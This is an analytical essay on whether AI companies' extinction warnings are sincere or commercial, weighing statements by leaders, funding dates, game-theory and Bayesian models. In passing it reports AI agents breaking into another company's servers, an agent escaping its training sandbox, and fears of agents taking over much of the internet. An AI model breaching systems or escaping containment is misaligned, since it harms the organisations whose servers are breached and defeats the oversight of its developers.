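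Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence. In 2016 an interviewer had asked Mark Zuckerberg of Meta whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". His successor as chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote to shareholders in April 2024 about benefits that would "astound us all" and did not mention extinction. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train large models, told the *New Yorker* that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". (Smith's cursed microwave came later.)

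Lovely also repeats a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. In 2014 Zuckerberg, who did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI, invited Musk to a meeting, hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings. If the story is accurate, the head of a large AI developer had considered how warnings would affect his business and concluded that they would bring regulation.

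Some companies are hard to classify. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, although its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was not worried. Sundar Pichai of Google said in an April 2023 broadcast that the downside of AI was that humanity at some point "loses control of the technology it's developing". That is an extinction warning if he meant a permanent loss of control, but the broadcast presented it as a remark about disinformation and fake images.

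By late 2026 the two groups had moved somewhat closer together. Microsoft has changed its tone more than most. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* describes Microsoft's new superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, who promised a "humanist superintelligence" that would serve people. Zuckerberg, who had found the fear hysterical, now talks about keeping humanity in control of superintelligence. Both men acknowledge the danger as part of a promise, which is milder than anything Anthropic says. Huang has not changed his position. In June 2025 he said that he disagreed with almost everything Dario Amodei said about AI. Amazon does not seem to have changed its position either.

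The companies that had already warned of extinction now also talk about slowing down. Musk and Demis Hassabis have both said they would like to slow down under the right conditions, and in the fall of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed limits on the pace of AI development.

### Would every company warn if warnings paid?

People who think the warnings are sincere often cite this split as evidence that warnings probably do not attract customers or capital. They argue that Meta, Amazon and Nvidia want both as much as Anthropic does, and would have copied the warnings if frightening people were a good way to get them. Instead, these companies spent years telling people not to worry.

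The argument works well against the theory Lovely set out to test. If the industry had wanted the public to fear extinction, more than three laboratories and Musk would have warned of it, and the industry's richest members would not have contradicted those warnings.

This argument is much weaker against the claim that warnings benefit some companies. When most companies offer optimism, one can gain by offering caution because the others do not. Suppose ten companies compete for researchers, and 30 percent of the researchers will work only for a company that admits the danger. The rest prefer one that does not talk about it. A single company that warns gets the whole 30 percent, while the other nine share 70 percent, a little under 8 percent each. A second and a third company would also gain by warning. With three companies warning, all ten get 10 percent each. A fourth would get only 7.5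 percent if it joined them, so the remaining seven do better to stay optimistic.

Companies also differ in how much a warning would hurt them. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who trains large models, so a law that slowed training would reduce its sales, and it has no chatbot that could make up the loss by gaining a reputation for caution. Meta sells advertising and already had plenty of trouble with legislators. Anthropic sold almost nothing but access to its models and needed some way to stand out from a larger competitor. Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic, so they gain if its warnings make it more valuable, even while their own chief executives stay optimistic.

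In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei comes close to confirming that caution attracts people. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. He sees a similar effect "sometimes" with customers and the media, and he thinks these forces are very strong and that people underestimate them.

But he also describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, so that those companies will adopt the practice too. A company that benefited from being the only cautious one would want its rivals to stay careless. The request does also let Anthropic boast to them. And a company could adopt the practices he is talking about, such as testing models or letting outsiders inspect them, without mentioning extinction.

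The lack of convergence therefore refutes only the broad version of the marketing hypothesis, that warning is good business for any AI company. The narrow version could still be true, but it is harder to test because it is about as consistent with four companies warning as with two. But it does predict that more companies will warn as more people come to want caution, which might explain what OpenAI did in 2026.

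### Altman's changes of tone

Sam Altman was warning of extinction in 2015, before OpenAI existed. In May 2023, around the time of his Senate testimony, he and two colleagues published a post on governing superintelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes their prediction that such systems "will have power beyond any technology yet created". Altman signed the extinction statement the same month.

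By November 2023, Sam Altman sounded more optimistic. "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct," he said in an interview shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him. "I think it's going to be great." His September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, did not mention extinction.

Lovely's explanation is that as the laboratories grew, their leaders had to deal with investors, lawyers and above all regulators, and became more careful about calling their products deadly. The dates fit this well. Altman published the essay on September 23, 2024. Six days later Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the California safety bill that OpenAI had opposed, and three days after that OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion. An essay about the danger of extinction would have been awkward for the company while it was opposing the bill or raising money.

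A more cynical reading is that Altman used warnings of extinction to attract donors and researchers while OpenAI was a small nonprofit, then dropped them once it had a product and regulation became the larger worry. Nobody outside OpenAI can rule this out. Even on this reading, the warnings seem to have stopped being useful to him as the company got richer.

In 2026 Altman began criticizing other people's warnings. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that he made the accusation on a podcast, after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April. His opinion deserves some weight, because few people know more about what sells AI. But he was talking about his main competitor's best product, and he had not withheld a comparable model himself that month.

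Sam Altman also had a personal reason to dislike alarm. According to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in April, then drove to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to kill everyone inside. Altman asked the public for a calmer debate. Platformer's columnist asked who had inflamed it in the first place. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

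That June OpenAI published another mainly optimistic statement, *Built for broad benefit*, in which it promises to spread the gains of AI widely and describes itself as "clear-eyed about the risks". On June 8 it also disclosed that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, but said it had not decided on the timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

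In September Altman changed direction again, telling the United Nations Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI. On November 30 he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. A laboratory would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. They suggested measuring ability by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it.

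They were still making promises. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the same post on AI's help with science, new businesses and treatments for disease, and its statement that "it is imperative to continue building smarter AI". Landymore found it comical that the head of one of the biggest AI laboratories would worry about the speed of AI as if someone else were in charge of it.

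One possible explanation for the change is commercial. In August, OpenAI's finance chief told staff that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) also reports that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue and that OpenAI's losses had widened. Perhaps Altman saw a more cautious rival pull ahead and decided to copy the message he had mocked in the spring. Another possible explanation is legal. Two weeks before the proposal, California had sued OpenAI for building AI without adequate safeguards, which gave the company good reason to propose some.

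The simplest explanation for Altman's change of tone is that OpenAI had a frightening few months. Its agents broke into another company's servers in July. In September, Constantin reports, an agent escaped the sandbox that should have confined it during training. OpenAI says it then paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". These events probably influenced Altman the most, because they also explain why his tone changed in the fall and not in April, when Anthropic was already winning customers. But all three motives were present by November, and no one can tell from his statements alone how much each mattered.

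### Amodei's two subjects

Amodei's message has been steadier. In February 2024, Axios reported that he estimated a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI could destroy humanity and thought that otherwise things would go "really, really great". Anthropic had raised $7.3 billion by then. He has since emphasized the benefits in October 2024 and the dangers in January 2026, and he defended his balance between them in August 2026.

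Amodei's essays are less different from one another than their titles suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei feels obliged to open with stories about AI's great potential, and that he asserts a good outcome more than he argues for it. Amodei begins *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his September call to slow down, by recalling that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He writes that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". In 2024 he had counted that period from the arrival of powerful AI, so his promise became more definite in an essay meant to warn.

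What he asks for has changed most. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. He compares such research to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By September 2026 he wanted every company to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of agents could behave. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

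Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, compared him to a baker who warns people about his own bread. Vonk also noted that only the first of the essay's three steps was a commitment: Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Limits on the pace of progress depended on other companies and governments.

The November essay contained firmer commitments. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and this delay could grow over time. Anthropic had also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and behavior.

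### Warnings, promises and money

If companies warn of extinction to attract capital, they should warn most when investors are deciding. Promises of cures should be more common at other times, or at least should not replace the warnings while companies are raising money. The dates of the best-known statements allow a rough check.

The amounts for 2026 come from Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026), CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and H24info's *IA* (2026), which reports a $65 billion round in May.

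| Date | Statement | Main message | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 30, 2023 | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis sign the extinction statement | Warning | Anthropic had announced $450 million a week earlier |
| Sept. 23, 2024 | Altman, *The Intelligence Age* | Promise | OpenAI announced $6.6 billion 9 days later |
| Oct. 11, 2024 | Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | Promise | Amazon announced another $4 billion for Anthropic 42 days later |
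| Late Jan. 2026 | Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | Warning | Anthropic announced $30 billion on Feb. 12 |
| Apr. 7, 2026 | Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview | Warning | Anthropic announced $65 billion 51 days later |
| June 2026 | OpenAI, *Built for broad benefit* | Promise | OpenAI disclosed its listing plans on June 8 |
| Sept. 12, 2026 | Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Warning | Anthropic sold shares to the public 68 days later |
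| Nov. 30, 2026 | Amodei, *Part 2* | Warning | 11 days after Anthropic's listing |
| Nov. 30, 2026 | Altman and Brockman propose limits | Warning | OpenAI planned to list in 2027 or sooner |

The two cases from 2024 count against the hypothesis. Both chief executives wrote about how wonderful the future could be when their companies were about to receive billions of dollars. Amodei had a reputation for gloom at the time, and if he had thought it attracted investors, he probably would not have chosen October 2024 to write at length about curing disease.

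The idea that companies warn when they are seeking money looks much stronger in the cases from 2026. Amodei published a long warning a few weeks before Anthropic announced $30 billion in funding, and the company called a model too dangerous to release less than two months before it announced $65 billion. In a September essay, he asked the world to slow AI down while he was preparing what became the largest stock market listing in history. *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic had filed confidentially for its own listing at the start of June, so he wrote the essay knowing that a listing was near.

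These coincidences are less impressive than they look, because Anthropic has announced a large new investment roughly every four months since 2023. If the announcements were evenly spaced, a statement on a randomly chosen day would have a 50 percent chance of falling within the 60 days before one. The table has four warnings from Anthropic or its chief executive, leaving out November 30 because nobody knows what investment will follow it. Two of the four, in January and April 2026, fall within 60 days before a new investment, which is the number expected by chance. The result is also weak because extending the window by eight days would add the September essay and make it three of four.

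The table also covers only famous statements, and companies may announce a financing months after negotiations began. A fairer test would collect every public statement by these companies under a rule fixed in advance, and have people who could not see the dates classify each one as a warning or a promise. If warnings made up 60 percent of statements before financings and 40 percent at other times, researchers would need about 100 statements from each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Finding 200 should be easy because the companies' executives speak publicly so often.

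Technical events explain the dates of the later warnings at least as well as financial events do. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking. Amodei wrote about the Hugging Face agents less than three weeks after METR published its investigation of them. Financial events do not explain why he chose that subject in September, though they might have influenced how much publicity he wanted.

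Securities law also complicates the comparison between 2024 and 2026. American rules limit how a company may promote its shares while it prepares a public offering. An essay praising Anthropic's prospects could have caused trouble with regulators that September, whereas a call to slow the industry down was much less likely to look like an attempt to sell shares. The prospectus had to disclose serious risks, but no rule obviously required the company to include the acknowledgment, quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, that concern about existential risk exists even "within our organization".

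Amodei's November essay is better evidence of why he warns than anything he published before the listing. Anthropic already had its $81.3 billion, so if he had warned only to sell those shares, he could have stopped. He published another warning eleven days later and announced a delay to the next model. This counts against the crudest version of the hypothesis, although Anthropic may still want to sell more shares, and its employees certainly will.

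Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent, to $98.85, in early trading on the news. Because the company now has a public share price, this is one of the first chances to see how investors react to a laboratory's warning, but the rise is easy to overinterpret. The shares had closed their first day at $97.17, dipped below $83 the following week, and recovered to about $91.50 before the essay appeared. Since they had lost more than 14 percent and regained 10 percent in about a week, an 8 percent rise may well have been ordinary volatility. Investors also learned several other things that day, including that Anthropic's own waiting period would be far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wanted the law to require.

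## Whether warning is a rational choice, and what it reveals

A company that is thinking of warning about extinction has to weigh gains with some audiences against losses with others. Compared with saying nothing, a message is worth

value = gains with customers, investors, recruits and the public − (increase in the probability of restriction × cost of restriction)

Any of these gains can be negative. Restriction means any law, government order or court judgment that costs the company money. A message that calms legislators makes restriction less likely, so the last term becomes a gain.

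Suppose an extinction warning raises the chance of a restrictive law from 5 to 7 percent, and the law would cost the company $10 billion. The expected cost of the warning is 2 percent of $10 billion, or $200 million. Savings on engineers' pay alone might cover that. Rival companies offer the best engineers eight- or nine-figure pay, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, so if ten engineers each took $20 million less to work for a company that admits the danger, the company would save $200 million. But if the law would cost $100 billion, as a long ban on training new models might, the expected cost of the warning would be $2 billion, and the same savings would cover only a tenth of it.

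Nobody has published real figures for these terms. The evidence can at best suggest their signs, with a plus meaning that the company gains.

| Effect on the company | Benefit promise | Extinction warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Probably + | Unclear | Probably + |
| Investors | Probably + | Unclear | Probably + |
| Recruits | Unclear | Probably + | Probably + |
| Public | + for cures, − for automation | 0 or − | Unclear |
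| Lawmakers | + | Probably − | Unclear |
| Courts | − if the claim is specific and false | − with injured people, + with shareholders | Unclear |

If a company could send only one message, it would do better to promise cures. But nearly every company promises benefits anyway, so the practical question is what it gains by adding a warning. The most likely gain is easier recruitment. A warning may also make the promise more believable and give the company's forecasts some legal protection. However, it raises the risk of restriction, which could easily outweigh these gains.

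A cynical company also needs to convince investors that AI is extremely powerful without convincing legislators that it may kill everyone, since that belief would give legislators a strong reason to shut the company down.

At a private meeting with investors and advisers in early 2026, one of Anthropic's directors suggested to Dario Amodei a publicity campaign about drug discovery and other benefits, like those Microsoft and Facebook had run in their heyday. Amodei refused immediately. People who were there recalled him saying that this time the matter was more existential, according to a report by The Information, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026).

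This is some of the best evidence against the marketing hypothesis as it applies to Anthropic. A director suggested cures as a way to improve the company's image, and the chief executive rejected the idea for a reason unrelated to sales, though he may also have had an undisclosed commercial reason. One investor told The Information that Amodei was more like a religious leader than a chief executive, which suggests that the investor did not admire his marketing.

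### One company's gain and the industry's loss

A warning of extinction can help the AI company that issues it while hurting the industry as a whole. The usual reply to the marketing hypothesis, that a company interested only in profit would talk about cures, does not account for this because it treats the industry as a single company.

Suppose a warning brings the speaker a private gain *g*, such as researchers who want to work for a cautious company. It also costs the whole industry *c*, by making laws against AI more likely, and the speaker bears a share *s* of that cost. Warning pays for the speaker when

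g > s × c

Suppose *g* is $200 million, *c* is $1 billion and *s* is 0.15. The speaker gains $200 million and bears $150 million of the cost, so it comes out $50 million ahead. Its rivals bear the other $850 million, and the industry loses $800 million overall. (If the speaker's gain came entirely from its rivals, as when it hires a researcher they would otherwise have hired, the industry would lose the full $1 billion.) A factory that pollutes a river is in a similar position, because it keeps the profit but shares the harm with everybody downstream.

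A promise of cures makes people more favorable to AI in general, so much of the benefit goes to rivals. If a promise is worth 10 units to the industry and the company making it receives 15 percent of that, the company gains 1.5, which is still more than the 0.5 it would gain from warning. But it can do both, and would gain 2 if the two effects add together.

The argument about cures therefore explains what the companies would say if they acted together, but it doesn't show that a single company would lose money by adding a warning.

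Other people in the industry do behave as if the warnings hurt them. Gavin Baker complained that Amodei should be a better advocate "for his own industry", and 凤凰网's translation adds that the heads of Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta had all recently criticized him, directly or indirectly. Some of them thought he was too gloomy about AI or had too much power. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes a wave of online attacks on people who warn about AI, and argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting many of them. Some of the attackers say the warnings are meant to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. If they are right, the warnings benefit those two companies while harming the whole industry, as in the example.

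The example also predicts that companies will warn less as they grow. With these numbers, a company that bears more than 20 percent of the industry's cost loses by warning. Sam Altman's change of tone up to 2025 fits this prediction fairly well. Anthropic does not fit, because it kept warning after it overtook OpenAI in revenue. Its share of the cost may still be modest, since the industry includes Nvidia and the large cloud companies, or its gain from warning may have grown along with its share. But the theory is weaker if it needs such explanations for the company that warns most.

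The speaker may also bear more of the cost than its size suggests. In June 2026 the government made Anthropic withdraw two models that were already on sale. If Anthropic's warnings helped cause this, most of the damage fell on Anthropic itself. In the example, raising *s* from 0.15 to 0.25 turns the speaker's gain of 0.5 into a loss of 0.5. Whether it is rational to warn can therefore depend on small changes in numbers that nobody knows.

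### What an outsider can infer from a warning

Suppose an outsider wants to know whether a company is sincere, meaning that its leaders really believe AI could cause extinction. The outsider should ask how likely a sincere company would be to issue a warning, and how likely an insincere one would be to issue the same warning. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, then gives

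odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

Suppose, for illustration, that the outsider starts with even odds that the company is sincere, and that a sincere company would warn with probability 0.6 and an insincere one with probability 0.2. (A sincere company might stay silent because it feared regulation or did not want to alarm people.) The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.2, or 3, so a warning raises the odds that the company is sincere from 1:1 to 3:1, which is a probability of 0.75.

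If an insincere company would warn with probability 0.5, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2 and the probability of sincerity rises to about 0.55, so the outsider learns almost nothing from the warning.

| Chance that an insincere company warns | Likelihood ratio | Probability of sincerity after a warning | Probability of sincerity after silence |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
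| 0.6 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

The dispute over marketing is mostly about the first column. Alexander thinks warning of extinction as a marketing plot would be very stupid, so he should expect few insincere companies to try it. Someone who agrees with Serazio that doom is a savvy pitch should expect many to try it. If insincere companies were more likely to warn than sincere ones, a warning would be a reason to doubt the speaker's sincerity.

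Outsiders cannot reliably estimate how often unworried companies warn by counting cases, because an unworried executive who warned would look the same as a sincere one. The heads of Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia were unworried and for years did not warn, but outsiders know they were unworried only from their own statements. Their example is therefore weak evidence that unworried companies seldom warn.

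People also start from different opinions of the companies. Someone who gives Anthropic an 80 percent chance of being sincere reaches 92 percent after a warning with a likelihood ratio of 3, while someone who starts at 20 percent reaches only 43 percent. Karpf, a critic who studies the manifestos of technology executives, says nobody can read Amodei's September essay neutrally. In his view, people who think of Amodei as the good AI executive will find it responsible, and those who think he is a huckster will see more hucksterism. Karpf himself believes Amodei means what he writes.

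Repeating a warning adds much less evidence than the first warning did. If two warnings were independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, together they would take even odds to 9 to 1. But a company that has decided to use fear as advertising will do it again next year, so the second warning mostly reflects the same decision as the first.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a message *cheap talk* when it is free to send, commits the sender to nothing, and can't be checked. Signing a one-sentence statement about extinction comes close, as does calling for others to slow down. Anthropic once wrote that slowing AI development "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible, but that a slowdown might make everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. A critic in *Selling You The End Of The World* called this "zero calorie fantasy fluff".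 That is harsh, since the reasoning is coherent, but a company with no intention of slowing down could have written the same words.

A *costly signal* is an act that an insincere speaker would lose more than they gained by imitating. A warranty is an example. Suppose customers will pay $50 more for a refrigerator with a warranty, and a repair costs the maker $200. If 5 percent of a good maker's refrigerators break, the warranty costs that maker $10 per refrigerator. If 60 percent of a bad maker's refrigerators break, it costs that maker $120. Only the good maker profits from offering a warranty, so customers can take it as evidence of quality. The signal works because the warranty costs the bad maker more, and an expense that was the same for both makers would not distinguish them.

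Safety measures work somewhat differently, because a six-week delay costs a sincere company about as much money as it costs a cynical one, but the sincere company also cares about making the world safer. Suppose a delay costs $300 million in lost sales and earns back $100 million through a better reputation and fewer lawsuits. A cynical company won't delay, but a sincere one will if it thinks the added safety is worth more than the $200 million net loss. If the delay earns back $400 million, both kinds of company will delay, so outsiders can't tell from the delay which kind a company is.

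#### Delays, contracts and safeguards

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI questioned whether Anthropic was living up to its principles. Amodei answered by listing nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to the company. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, once it had better safeguards against hacking. Amodei thought the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

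The delay probably hurt Anthropic, because a lead in AI does not last. By October Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, could exploit software flaws nearly as well as Mythos. But the delay also helped the company. If criminals had used Mythos to rob banks in March, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and perhaps an even harsher government order than the one it got in June. The delay is much better evidence that Amodei fears cyberattacks than that he fears extinction.

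The same problem affects Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. *Anthropic：嘴上安全，心里生意？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that the company demanded a written promise that the military would not use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, and Anthropic lost a $200 million contract, worth about 2 percent of its annualized revenue at the end of 2025. The government also threatened to list it as a supply-chain risk, which could have cost it far more. A company that cared only about money would probably have signed without the promise. But one can object to autonomous weapons without thinking that AI will kill everybody, so the quarrel shows that Anthropic will give up revenue for some of its principles but is weaker evidence that its extinction warnings are sincere.

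Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are more relevant, since an engineered plague is one way AI might help cause a catastrophe. Amodei says that biologists joke about how strict the safeguards are and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. If rivals do this, some customers must dislike the safeguards, and the cost to Anthropic is real. Much other safety spending is harder to interpret. For example, research on making models follow instructions also makes them more useful to paying businesses.

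Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the decisions on Amodei's list came at substantial cost and doesn't consider any of them a nefarious scheme. However, he thinks other considerations, some of them not obvious to the public, forced the company to make several of them. He also goes through Calvin's list of nine items on the other side, which includes deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Amodei replied that the computing deals were ordinary business from before his call to slow down, and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

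Calvin's most damaging point concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing dangerous models. The third version dropped the company's commitment to slow or stop development on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He may be right that the old rule was unwise when rivals had no such rule. But a promise to stop is a useful signal only if the company will keep it even when stopping would hurt its business, and outsiders now have less reason to believe Anthropic's next promise of this kind.

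Amodei's promise to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic raises a similar doubt. Karpf asks who will pay them. He argues that they will not be independent if their salaries come from the people who fund the company, and that if they earn a fifth of what the employees at the next desk earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. In his view, such monitoring works in banking only because the government requires it. If he is right, the evaluators would cost Anthropic little and make it look responsible, which is what a cynical company would want. But they might still find something embarrassing, so a company with a lot to hide would risk exposure by letting them in.

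Karpf also thinks Amodei's ambition outweighs his worry: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." OpenAI, by contrast, ruled out going public in 2026, according to 虎嗅网, which reports that Altman called a listing unwise while work on safety was unfinished. But the delay may not be a costly signal, because OpenAI's losses had widened and Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue, which may have given it other reasons to wait. Anthropic's decision to go ahead doesn't prove that its leaders are insincere, either. They think they have to stay at the frontier to influence the other companies, and that takes an enormous amount of money.

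#### People who gave up money to warn

Employees who give up shares when they leave their companies provide clearer evidence. Alexander mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity. OpenAI backed down after the terms became public, but Kokotajlo refused before he knew it would. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic in September 2026.

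It is hard to see how a company would benefit from arranging these resignations. Coxon attacked his employer just as it was preparing to sell shares, and lawyers and legislators could quote him. He may have gained fame and future job offers, but if he mainly wanted money, he could have kept quiet and waited a few weeks for the listing. He and Kokotajlo are therefore very probably sincere. Their resignations are weaker evidence that the chief executives, who stayed, or the thousands of employees who did not resign are sincere.

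#### Building it anyway

The companies' continued development of AI is also evidence. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, writes that when people think AI may destroy the world and keep building it at full speed, a natural reaction is to wonder whether it is "some kind of death cult". In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he criticizes a strategy that Alexander defends, in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can and use their lead to make it safe before anyone else catches up. Buterin finds the reasoning much more thoughtful than that of people who simply want America to dominate, but thinks the two plans are nearly the same in practice.

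Bayes' rule can account for the company's decision to keep building. Suppose a sincere company would keep building with probability 0.5, and an insincere one certainly would. Seeing the company keep building halves the odds that it is sincere. If a warning had raised the outsider's probability of sincerity to 0.75, it falls to 0.6. If the warning had raised it only to 0.55, it falls to about 0.38, which is lower than it was before the warning.

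The first of those probabilities could well be higher than 0.5. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca) that the chief executives are scared of what they are a few years from building and would like somebody to defuse the race, but generally don't believe anybody can. He listed other motives too, including making "tons of money". Amodei gives a more hopeful reason. He believes people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Someone who thinks the danger from AI is serious but manageable can keep building it without contradiction. But nobody outside the company can tell what evidence would change his mind.

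People who fear AI and conclude that nobody should build it usually leave the industry or never join. Because of this selection effect, nearly all the worried people who run AI companies think that building it helps, so they can sincerely hold a view that also suits their interests.

### Witnesses with less to gain

An outsider who doesn't trust the companies can look at what their leaders said before they had companies. In October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, Amodei took part in a discussion of the danger from superintelligence. Alexander links to the 62-page record. In 2017, when he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei told an interviewer that he worried about competing laboratories neglecting safety and hoped they could learn to cooperate.

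That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that he suggested a coalition of laboratories to prevent an arms race, and that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. The Information also reports that before OpenAI trained GPT-3, Amodei's safety team worried that the model might reach human-level intelligence, and that this concern delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment for months.

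An executive has little reason to perform for customers in a private meeting, and in 2013 Amodei had no customers. This early behavior is therefore much stronger evidence that he believes his warnings than anything he has published since founding Anthropic. He could still have been sincere then and be exploiting the belief now. But people seldom keep professing such a belief after abandoning it, and a critic who thinks Amodei did so should say when.

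Altman, too, was warning about AI before OpenAI existed. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* is one of a set of answers to readers from researchers who say they told him and Elon Musk, before the two co-founded the company, that starting it seemed foolish and would probably increase the danger. Krueger told the Canadian committee that it is "demonstrably false" to call the fear of extinction a corporate stunt, although he acknowledged that the chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

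Many people who work outside the companies are now worried. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in 2024, most of them academics who had presented papers at large conferences. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. Alexander uses the survey to argue that experts without a stake are as worried as those with one.

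The survey is good evidence that fear of AI is not limited to people who sell it, but weaker evidence of how large the danger is. Researchers who know how to train a model are not necessarily good at predicting society thirty years ahead, and those who cared about the subject may have been more willing to answer. Academics also have a financial interest, since fear of AI can bring in grants. Some had surely read the companies' warnings, so their views are not completely independent of them.

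People with the least financial stake in AI often know the least about it. Lina Khan had no shares to promote when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission and put the chance that AI would kill everyone at about 15 percent, but she had no special knowledge of how future systems would behave. Engineers who have seen unreleased models know much more about them, but most own part of a company whose value depends on AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are unusually helpful witnesses because they have the expertise but no company to promote. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Yann LeCun, who shared their Turing Award, says he is not worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. It would be inconsistent to dismiss Amodei because he has something to sell and then trust LeCun's reassurance without considering his financial interest too.

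### Sincere people can be wrong

A company that makes smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, which is a reason to check its figures but not to think that fires are harmless.

Sincere people can be completely mistaken. In the 1840s the American preacher William Miller persuaded thousands of people that Christ was about to return, and his followers settled on October 22, 1844. Some of them left their crops in the fields or gave away their property, which shows that they meant what they said. Nothing happened that day. An engineer who gives up $2 million likewise shows that he is afraid, but the size of his sacrifice doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

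Bayes' rule shows that a company's motives for warning of extinction should have little effect on an outsider's estimate of the risk. Suppose the outsider thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI poses a serious risk of extinction. A sincere company knows something about the subject but can be wrong, so suppose it would warn with probability 0.6 if the risk were serious and 0.4 if it were not. Its warning has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the outsider's estimate from 10 percent to about 14 percent. A company that warns only to make money would warn equally often in either case, so its warning has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the estimate at 10 percent.

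Exposing a company as cynical should therefore lower the outsider's estimate from 14 percent back to 10, not to zero. Critics who move from "the companies are using this fear" to "there is nothing to fear" skip this step. People who think that proving Amodei's sincerity would win the argument should also be disappointed, because it would add only about four percentage points. A listener who thought the companies were much better informed than everyone else would put the number higher, but it would still depend on what the companies knew rather than how earnestly they said it.

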